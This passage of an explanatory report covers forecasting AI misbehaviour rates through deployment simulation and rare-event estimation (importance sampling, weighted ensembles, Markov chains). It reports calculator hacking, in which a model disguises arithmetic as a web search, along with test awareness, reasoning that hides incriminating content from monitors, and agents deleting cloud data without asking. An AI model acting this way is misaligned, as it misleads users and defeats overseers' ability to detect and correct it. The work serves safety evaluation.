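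OpenAI's usual pre-release test, Challenging Prompts, is the fixed set of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly, and it covers nine of the content categories. In 13 cases, the real rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. The simulation was wrong only about the rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2, described earlier.

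The two methods gave different answers in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of those concerned extremism, where none of the four models had failed any of the challenging prompts, so the test based on those prompts predicted no change and was counted as wrong. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than a coin toss.

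Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The correlation between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91 across 60 pairs.

That correlation is not very impressive, because some categories are about a hundred times as common as others and any sensible guess would put them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between the forecasts and the real rates, compared with 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods.

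### Assuming that nothing changes

Williams and colleagues had anticipated this comparison. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real rates, they registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change. They scored each forecast p by

−[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N,

where N is the number of real replies sampled and K is the number that the judge flagged. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising.

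The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave p = 0.66. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. These are some of the individual forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000, from the tables that Williams and colleagues published:

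| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The score gives most weight to common failures. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, and it hurt the simulation's score more than the forecast for calculator hacking, which was too low by a factor of 21. The excellent forecast for lying about tools nearly offset the error on fabricated facts. Because the score depends so much on a few categories, I would read p = 0.66 as a failure to show an advantage, not as proof that there is none.

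The simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI argues that large changes are the ones that matter for a release decision, which seems right, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. Eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 implied a change of at least 1.5 times from GPT-5.2's real rates, and three of those (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) had the wrong direction.

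### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is when the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Someone who sees that the model "searched" may trust the answer more than they should. OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the developer wanted.

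For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate more than tripled to 35.2. A small sample can't explain the error, because 200,000 replies (roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study) would contain about 70 cases at the real rate and three or four at the predicted rate.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find unfamiliar failures. The researchers' audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment found it, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. The researchers knew of no other significant new kind of misconduct in ChatGPT over the period. Because this is a single, fairly common failure found in retrospect, it is weak evidence that the audit would detect a rarer one.

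### When the forecasts were made

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model was released. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so those rates couldn't have influenced the new forecasts, but OpenAI didn't have the new forecasts when it decided to release the model.

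The team then found two mistakes in the comparison figures. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and they had calculated the challenging-prompts forecasts incorrectly. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. The results at each stage were:

| Forecasts | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
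| 20 April, outcomes unseen | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes known | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say that the last comparison with the challenging prompts shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The challenging prompts were also a fairly weak baseline. To turn test scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the results of only three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

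### Errors from the environment and from the prompts

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers used the comparison described earlier, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from before and after its release in the same simulated environment. The difference between those two results is the effect of the prompts. The difference between the result on post-release conversations and GPT-5.4's real rate is the effect of the environment, because the model and the source of the prompts are the same.

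The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from the real ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was accurate.

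If the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, comparing two simulations removes the distortion. OpenAI now reports its forecasts this way. In the GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report released with the model in July 2026, OpenAI compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same kind of traffic. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about the same amount of forbidden content overall, but 40% more sexual content and roughly 40% fewer bad mental health replies, and would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 and didn't correct for testing many categories, so with 20 categories, up to two "significant" changes could be due to chance.

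The same card reports a check of the simulation itself, in which GPT-5.5 answered its own past conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misconduct, and several of the misconduct errors were too large to be noise.

OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much. It had warned in the GPT-5.5 card that its internal processing and the traffic could drift. This is a weakness, since the comparison after release distinguishes a forecast from an ordinary test result. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping a working copy of the old pipeline or by rerunning the old forecast with the new pipeline.

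### Drift within a deployment

Rates also change while a model is deployed. Williams and colleagues compared week-to-week variation within a deployment with the change from one model to the next. The variation within a deployment was larger for the median category, but the change between models was larger for the categories with the biggest changes.

People ask about different things as news breaks, school terms begin and new features appear. OpenAI also updates the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation) and adjusts other parts of the product without releasing a new model. The study can't separate these causes. Some of the variation is probably also chance, because the GPT-5.1 sample had about 50,000 conversations in each of its four weeks. A failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear in that sample about five times a week.

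The forecasts used conversations from a long stretch of the previous deployment, which can give broader coverage and even out seasonal effects. For GPT-5.4, the sample of GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, more than a month before the new model came out. Williams and colleagues now think the most recent conversations might have been better. They checked the forecasts against GPT-5.4's real rates over two weeks in March, but because of drift, a forecast that was right for those weeks could have been wrong by May.

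### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The researchers therefore gave complete conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

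| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The traditional tests included coding and mathematics benchmarks as well as tests for deception and cheating. Their format often revealed that they were tests, for example through exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

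Models were slightly less suspicious of being tested in the simulation than in real use. A reply under the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggested this was because models start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and these events are less common in a simulation without realistic tools.

These results are strong evidence that real prompts remove the obvious clues. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which the earlier replies were also its own. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation that an older model began, and a more capable model might detect the difference in style.

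### Simulating an agent's tools

Forecasting is harder for coding agents than for chat, because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' response to each command.

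The test used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The tool simulator could read the original session and reuse its results when the new model gave the same command. It also had a copy of the code from the time of the session, in which it could run commands safely, along with a database of past commands and results and read-only access to network services.

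A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. The simulated ending fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misconduct roughly matched the real ones.

OpenAI has since used the method on two newer models. It predicted more serious misconduct, such as deleting cloud data without asking, for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' real use found increases of similar size. Some of the simulated sessions continued employees' work with a late test version of GPT-5.6, which should have made the prediction easier.

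OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, run with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%), a fall of 53%. Allowing for sampling error, the fall could be from about 30% to 70%.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Openly stated suspicion therefore can't explain the drop, but suspicion that Astra left out of its reasoning still could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in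 its reasoning. Since the judge relies on that reasoning, part of the measured drop could be due to misconduct becoming harder to detect.

### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply.

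Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time. This is clearly better than chance, but a regulator who relied on them would be wrong in more than a third of comparisons.

Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 also showed up in the WildChat data at close to its real rate, although the original conversations predate the behaviour by more than a year. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misconduct involving agents and tools as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two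 user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. In Williams and colleagues' test, hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misconduct from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Hiding the reasoning matters more for some failures, such as concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled in Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, as one would expect when the judge can't see how unsure the model was.

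WildChat's main advantage is that anyone can use it to give the same prompts to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag responses it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of those models were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Petri targets rarer and more serious misconduct, so the agreement may only mean that both rankings mostly reflect common faults. GPT-5.4 might also judge OpenAI models too leniently. Replacing it with a second OpenAI model barely changed the ranking, but this can't rule out the bias because both judges might share it.

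No comparable check exists of forecasts based on WildChat against other companies' real traffic. Outsiders also need access to a model before its release to forecast anything. Without early access, they can use WildChat only to audit models already in use.

### The floor

OpenAI puts the method's limit at 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate at which a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average. The lowest detectable rate is higher for failures that nobody has listed. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would always notice a new kind of failure if the sample contained at least ten examples. Under that assumption, even about 700,000 conversations were only enough to rule out new kinds of failure more common than about 1 in 35,000.

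A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, as Pinterest does with its risk scores. This would help detect rarer failures that past conversations can trigger, but it wouldn't help with failures that depend on something the old model couldn't do.

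## How does importance sampling measure a rare answer to one prompt?

Deployment simulation generates one new reply per conversation, so it provides little information about the risk of any single prompt. Measuring a per-prompt risk of one in 10,000 by direct sampling, with a standard error of 10% of that risk, takes about a million replies to the same prompt. Importance sampling needs far fewer because the evaluator draws replies from a proposal, often an altered copy of the model that produces harmful replies much more frequently. The evaluator then reweights the replies, as Pinterest does with its sampled posts.

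### The estimator

For a fixed prompt, write p(y) for the probability that the real model produces reply y, and q(y) for the probability that the proposal produces it. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 if not. The per-prompt risk is

r = Σ p(y) · h(y), summed over all possible replies y.

The evaluator draws n replies from the proposal and calculates

estimate of r = (1/n) · Σ h(y) · p(y) / q(y), summed over the n replies drawn.

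Each harmful reply adds its weight, p(y)/q(y), to the sum, and harmless replies add nothing. If the proposal makes a harmful reply 2,000 times as likely as the real model does, that reply adds 1/2,000.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals r on average over many repetitions. The proposal produces reply y with probability q(y), so the average contribution of one draw is Σ q(y) · h(y) · p(y)/q(y). The q(y) cancels and leaves Σ p(y) · h(y), which is r. This works for any proposal that can produce every harmful reply the real model can. If q(y) is zero for one of them, that reply never enters the sample and the estimate is too low on average.

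The weights are easy to calculate for a language model, because it computes a probability for each token as it generates text, and the product of these is the probability of the whole reply. Suppose a harmful reply has three tokens, to which the real model gives probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.2, while the proposal gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The products are 0.0001 and 0.2, so the weight is 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. Most replies have hundreds of tokens, and small differences multiply. If the proposal makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 17,000 times as likely.

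### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the real model does:

q(y) = p(y) · h(y) / r.

Every weight would then equal r, and a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown r. A practical proposal should approximate it by making harmful replies common and raising the probability of each by about the same factor.

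Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, derive a variance formula that contains both aims. In simpler notation, it is

(standard error / r)² = (1 − s + V) / (n · s).

Here s is the share of the proposal's replies that are harmful, and V measures how uneven the weights of those harmful replies are (the variance of the weights divided by the square of their average). A larger s reduces the error, but a proposal that raises s by concentrating on a few particular replies also increases V, which can cancel the reduction.

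### A worked example

Suppose the true probability of a harmful reply to a prompt is one in 10,000, and a proposal distribution gives harmful replies 20% of the time. The evaluator can draw at most 500 samples.

If a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt once in 10,000 times, about 95% of direct samples of 500 replies will contain no harmful reply. The other 5% will give an estimate of at least one in 500, which is at least 20 times too high.

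About 100 of the 500 replies sampled from the proposal are harmful. Their average weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the true risk. If all the weights are equal, V is zero and the standard error is about 9% of the risk. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million replies to reach the same standard error.

Uneven weights reduce this advantage. If the standard deviation of the weights is three times their average, V is 9 and the standard error rises to 31%. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 replies to match that, so the saving falls from a factor of 2,500 to about 200.

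Even with so few draws, a judge's false alarms can badly distort the estimate. The 400 or so harmless replies have an average weight of 1.25, because together they represent nearly all of the real model's probability. One false alarm at that weight would add 1.25/500, or 0.25%, to the estimate, which is 25 times the true risk. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, about a third of samples of 500 would contain at least one false alarm. People should therefore check every flagged reply that has a large weight.

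### When the proposal misses a kind of harm

Now suppose that in half of its harmful outputs the real model complies at once, and in the other half it refuses and then gives the answer anyway. When the proposal produces a harmful output, it nearly always complies at once. It refuses and then answers in only one of every 10,000 draws.

| Kind of harm | Probability, real model | Probability, proposal | Weight |
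|---|---|---|---|
| Complies at once | 0.00005 | 0.2 | 0.00025 |
| Refuses, then answers | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

About 95% of samples of 500 contain only the first kind of harmful reply. In those samples, the estimate is around 100 × 0.00025 / 500 = 0.00005, or 5 per 100,000, which is half the true risk. The estimate also looks precise because the 100 harmful replies all have the same weight. The usual 95% interval would run from about 4.1 to 5.9 per 100,000, which excludes the true figure of 10.

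In the remaining 5% of samples, a reply of the second kind appears and adds 0.5/500 = 0.001, which raises the estimate to about ten times the true risk. These rare overestimates balance the common underestimates, so the method is still unbiased, but that doesn't make a single run accurate. The true standard error is about 50 times the one calculated from a typical sample.

The proposal produces the second kind twice as often as the real model does, but it produces the first kind 4,000 times as often. More draws would eventually correct the estimate, but slowly. It takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the second kind at least once, and over 300,000 to bring the standard error down to 9%, which is only a quarter of the number direct sampling needs.

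Effective sample size, which Pinterest tracks, can't detect this problem because it uses only the weights of replies in the sample. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) gives an artificial case with eight separate clusters of outcomes. A sampler that reproduced only one cluster missed 87% of the probability, yet its effective sample size was 98% to nearly 100% of the draws. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) found in a simple test that the usual formula overstated the true value, and that the error grew as the proposal moved away from the target.

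An evaluator can look for kinds of harm the sample missed by using harmful replies from other sources, such as red-teaming or user complaints. With access to both models, the evaluator can calculate p(y) and q(y) for any existing reply, even if the proposal never produced it. If a known harmful reply has a weight thousands of times larger than those in the sample, the proposal probably produces that kind of harm too rarely. This check can't find a kind of harm that nobody has seen yet.

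### Less safe variants as proposals

Angell and colleagues use less safe variants of the target model as proposals to supply harmful replies, then weight those replies so that the estimate applies to the original model.

A variant that differs too much from the original model produces plenty of harmful replies, but their weights are very uneven, so the researchers keep the proposal close to the original. One way is to generate only the opening of a reply with the variant and the rest with the original. The later tokens then have the same probability under the proposal and the original, so they don't affect the weight. The researchers compare many settings on a tenth of the requests, pick the one that seems closest to the ideal proposal, and use it for all the requests.

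They tested the method on the five open models and 313 harmful requests described earlier. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted replies with one from 10,000 direct replies, and the two generally agreed. They report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000.

They also tried questions that don't ask for anything harmful, using 20 leading questions to test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for hallucination (making things up). One was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. On the two models tested, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. It helped most with sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

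The agreement is convincing for risks of one in 100 or one in 1,000, but less so for one in 10,000. At that risk, a sample of 10,000 direct replies contains one harmful reply on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. The comparison excludes requests with no harmful direct replies. For the remaining requests at this risk, the direct estimate would average about 1.6 in 10,000, so it is too high as well as noisy. The comparison also can't reveal the judge's errors, because both estimates depend on the same judge.

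Rewording a request can greatly change its estimated risk. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For a request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates were risky. Nobody has confirmed the lowest estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion. An estimate that low could mean that harm is extremely unlikely, or that the proposal missed the way it usually happens.

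These tests covered single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning first. A reasoning model can produce thousands of tokens before its answer, all of which enter the product that determines the weight. For a longer conversation, the evaluator would also have to simulate what the user says next. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the formula to both cases but leave the experiments to future work.

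### Training a proposal for rarer events

Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the harmful behaviour to build and tune the proposal, but these are hard to get when the behaviour is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with Iterative Unalignment, which trains a copy of the model to serve as the proposal.

Training uses a stand-in measure that rises as a reply gets closer to the event, so it can guide the proposal before the event has ever occurred. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the stand-in might be the probability of issuing a delete command. This would also reward harmless deletions, but those only waste draws, because the judge can discard them. A stand-in that leaves out some of the ways the harm can happen is much worse, because the proposal may then rarely produce them, and they would get enormous weights when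 it does.

Training also penalises the proposal for departing from the real model, so that it doesn't settle on a few easy ways of producing the event. The strength of the penalty adjusts to how uneven the observed weights are. Yang and colleagues chose a penalty that responds to replies the proposal produces too often, since these appear in a batch of its replies. They did not penalise V itself, although V is what increases the error, because the largest contributions to V come from replies that the proposal hardly ever produces. A batch therefore understates V most when coverage is worst.

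This reduces the risk of missing a kind of harm but doesn't remove it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can't recover routes that the stand-in consistently misses. In a preliminary test, they trained a proposal to produce the word "connect" and then used it to estimate the chance that either "connect" or another word would appear. Adding more alternatives made the estimates less accurate.

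Most of their events were of this simple type, in which a particular token appears in a short continuation. Such events are unrelated to harm, but they allow a proper check of the importance sampling estimate. At every position, the model computes a probability for every token, including those it doesn't choose. Averaging the particular token's probabilities over about a million ordinary continuations gives the true rate of an event near one in a billion to within about 1%, even if the token never appears.

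Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of 60 events in GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 10 million, and the researchers estimated each one repeatedly, using 128 replies per estimate. For a typical event, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 15 of the true probability. In another comparison, getting within a factor of ten took about 1,100 replies from the proposal, compared with 92 million from the model itself.

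Training uses a fixed amount of compute, equal to generating about 46,000 direct replies. Even with training included, the method needed about 950 times less compute than direct sampling in that comparison. Training isn't worthwhile for more common events. When the event was three words appearing in a set order, with a probability of about one in 10,000, the method used more than twice as much compute as direct sampling. The savings were also smaller on the larger Gemma-2 model, which has about 2.6 billion parameters, so they may not carry over to the much larger models that companies deploy.

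Yang and colleagues also show that average errors can hide a coverage failure. For one token with a probability near one in 10 billion, the estimates were widely scattered and consistently too low. Yet this token had the largest improvement over direct sampling in average squared error. An estimate can be too low by at most 100% but too high by any factor, so an estimator that nearly always misses the event can still score well. Yang and colleagues instead report the distance from the true probability, in powers of ten, within which 95% of the estimates fall.

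### Copying promising partial replies

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* generates every token with the real model rather than an altered one, but uses more computation on partial replies that seem likely to become harmful.

Suppose the evaluator starts 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses after 20 tokens. By then 96 have begun to refuse and four look promising, meaning more likely to turn harmful. The evaluator randomly discards some of the refusals and copies the promising replies, so that each group has 50. The groups keep their original total weights of 0.96 and 0.04, so each refusal now has a weight of 0.0192 and each promising reply 0.0008. The model then continues all 100. If five of the promising ones end up harmful, the estimate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%. Without copying, four promising replies, each with a 10% chance of ending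 up harmful, would yield no harmful reply about two-thirds of the time.

In practice, the evaluator pauses several times and uses more groups. Each group keeps its total weight, so bad grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. A missed kind of harm also affects the estimate less than in importance sampling. If one of the refusals turns harmful after all, it counts about twice as much as it would in direct sampling. In the earlier example, the missed kind of harm counted 2,000 times as much as the common one. However, copies share the same opening, so 50 replies that start from four openings contain less information than 50 independent ones.

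The researchers tested the method on toxic children's stories from a small model, using 14,336 replies per estimate. The probability of a toxic story was about 1.24 in 100,000, so direct sampling with the same budget would give an estimate of zero 84% of the time. The best version of the method did so in about 3% of runs. It grouped replies by the model's internal activity at first, then by a toxicity score once there was more text to score.

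The estimates still varied a lot. Over 40 runs, the best version averaged 1.29 in 100,000 with a standard deviation of 2.0, which made it only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling, and random grouping was worse still. In the same test, the method of Angell and colleagues had a standard deviation of 3.7, compared with about 2.9 for direct sampling. That is a poor result, but a few extreme runs can dominate a standard deviation, and the researchers were testing a rival method on a task it wasn't designed for. The average estimates don't show which method is more accurate either, because the reference value comes from only about 13 toxic stories among a million and has an error of about 28% itself.

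Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the rule changes. The researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the stories, which raised the true probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When they rescored the existing stories, most versions of weighted ensemble sampling gave estimates within about 2% of the new value. The method of Angell and colleagues gave 12.1 in 100,000, less than half the true value, because its proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories, the same coverage failure as in the worked example. A developer who broadens a rule should therefore build a new proposal before estimating the rate again.

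### Rewriting a reply in small steps

Dorman and colleagues use a Markov chain, a process in which each reply is a random modification of the one before. Each step cuts the current reply at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, with a preference for higher scores on whatever the evaluator wants to study. After many steps, the chain should produce replies in proportion to

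p(y) · e^(b · score(y)),

where b sets the strength of the preference. The researchers run the chain at a series of strengths, starting with weak ones, and combine the results with 200,000 direct replies. Neighbouring runs overlap, so the researchers can work out how much each strength distorts the frequencies and undo the distortion.

Because p(y) is a factor in both the real distribution and the altered one, it cancels from the weights. The evaluator therefore needs only the model's replies and their scores, not its token probabilities. An outside researcher could in principle use the method through any API that can continue a partly written reply.

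The researchers tested it on an even smaller story-writing model, mainly with one prompt about a rhinoceros. They didn't test for harm, but measured how often the stories were very hard to read and how often they were very probable or improbable. For each measure, they generated about 400 million tokens, the equivalent of 4.2 million directly sampled replies. The chain reached values orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could. The hardest stories to read were often highly repetitive. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, yet the model gave it a high probability.

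A chain takes time to reach the rare replies, and stopping early biases the result. Dorman and colleagues discarded the first tenth of each run and dropped runs that failed a standard convergence check. When they doubled the run length, some estimates for the rarest replies still changed by nearly their full value, so those estimates are reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

The chain also needs a score that rises gradually, because it has no direction to follow if almost every reply scores zero for harm. Yang and colleagues tested the method on five words of increasing rarity, using 38% more computing than Iterative Unalignment. The estimate was accurate for a word with a probability of 6 in 10,000 and about a third too low for one with a probability near 1 in 90,000. The chain never produced the three rarer words, so the method estimated their probability as zero. Yang and colleagues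 warn that a chain can pass the convergence check and still miss an event. Tuning the settings for each word might have helped, but they didn't do this.

### Access, cost and failure

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Replies only | About 100/r replies for a 10% error | Usually returns zero when the event is rare |
| Less safe variant | Model weights and examples of the harm | 500 to 1,000 replies per prompt, plus choosing a proposal | Misses a kind of harm and is usually too low |
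| Iterative Unalignment | Model weights and a stand-in measure | A training run for each event | Misses whatever the stand-in leaves out |
| Weighted ensemble | Continuing partial replies; internal activity for the best version | Thousands of replies in the rarest test, no training | Poor grouping makes it less efficient than direct sampling |
| Markov chain | Continuing partial replies and a smooth score | About 400 million tokens per measure in the original test | Never reaches the event, though the checks look fine |

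Developers have the access that every method requires, but outsiders can use the two most promising methods only on models with public weights. For a prompt with a risk of one in 1,000 or more, direct sampling is probably better even for a developer, because 10,000 replies would contain at least ten harmful ones on average and the estimate doesn't depend on choosing a good proposal distribution.

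Yang and colleagues could verify probabilities near one in a billion because the events they measured were words. These results are harder to apply to safety, because nobody has a comparable reference value for a harmful reply that only a judge can recognise. An evaluator could run two methods that are likely to fail in different ways, such as sampling from a less safe variant of the model and using a weighted ensemble, and treat a large disagreement as a warning. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since both methods could miss the same kind of harm.

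### From one prompt to a deployment rate

Even a perfect estimate of r(x) describes only one prompt, and none of these methods estimates how often people send that prompt. A prompt with a risk of one in 10,000 produces one harmful reply about every 19 years if ten people send it each week, but 1,000 a week if people send it 10 million times a week.

The exact prompt also matters, as the rewording experiment shows. People ask for the same thing in many ways, and the benchmark's wording may be much safer or riskier than theirs. Averaging the risk over 313 benchmark requests weights them equally, but some requests are more common than others in real traffic. The product may also add a system prompt, earlier turns or a filter, or use a different temperature. All of these can change the risk, so p(y) has to describe the model as the product runs it.

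An evaluator with access to real traffic can draw prompts at random and then use importance sampling to draw one or more replies to each. Averaging the weighted results gives an unbiased estimate of the overall rate R. This could save much work when the risk is spread over many prompts, but not when it is concentrated in a few. If one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including no dangerous ones, and changing how the replies are sampled cannot correct for their absence.

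## What if the dangerous prompts are rare too?

A model can answer nearly every prompt safely and still fail badly on a few that are too rare for a random sample to include. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) distinguishes failures that are rare because few prompts trigger them from failures that are rare among a model's responses to a single prompt.

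Researchers call the task low probability estimation. It starts from a specified distribution D over prompts and a yes-or-no property C of the model's output, such as whether it breaks a rule. The goal is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is a prompt drawn from D and M(x) is the model's output,

when this probability is too small for random sampling. Much of the work uses greedy decoding, so a prompt triggers the event either always or never. The per-prompt risk r(x) is then 1 or 0, and the overall rate is just the share of D that consists of triggering prompts.

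Wu and Hilton (2024) began this line of work for language models at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and studied how likely each model was to produce one particular token next. They built eight kinds of artificial prompt, such as random hexadecimal characters, or "He screamed:" followed by random capitals. A program picks each token of a prompt independently from known probabilities, so the exact probability of any prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

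They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind to establish the true output probabilities. For each kind of prompt, they then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so direct sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

### Searching for the prompts

Importance sampling can use a proposal that makes dangerous prompts, rather than dangerous replies, more common. Wu and Hilton tried two versions. ITGIS calculates how much each possible token at each position would raise the target token's score on average, then samples tokens with larger increases more often. It treats every position separately, so it can't capture patterns across positions, such as the target appearing only when the last two tokens match. MHIS can capture such patterns because it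 takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score.

Both versions have to find at least one prompt that triggers the event. If they don't, the estimate is zero.

### Extrapolating from the model's internal activity

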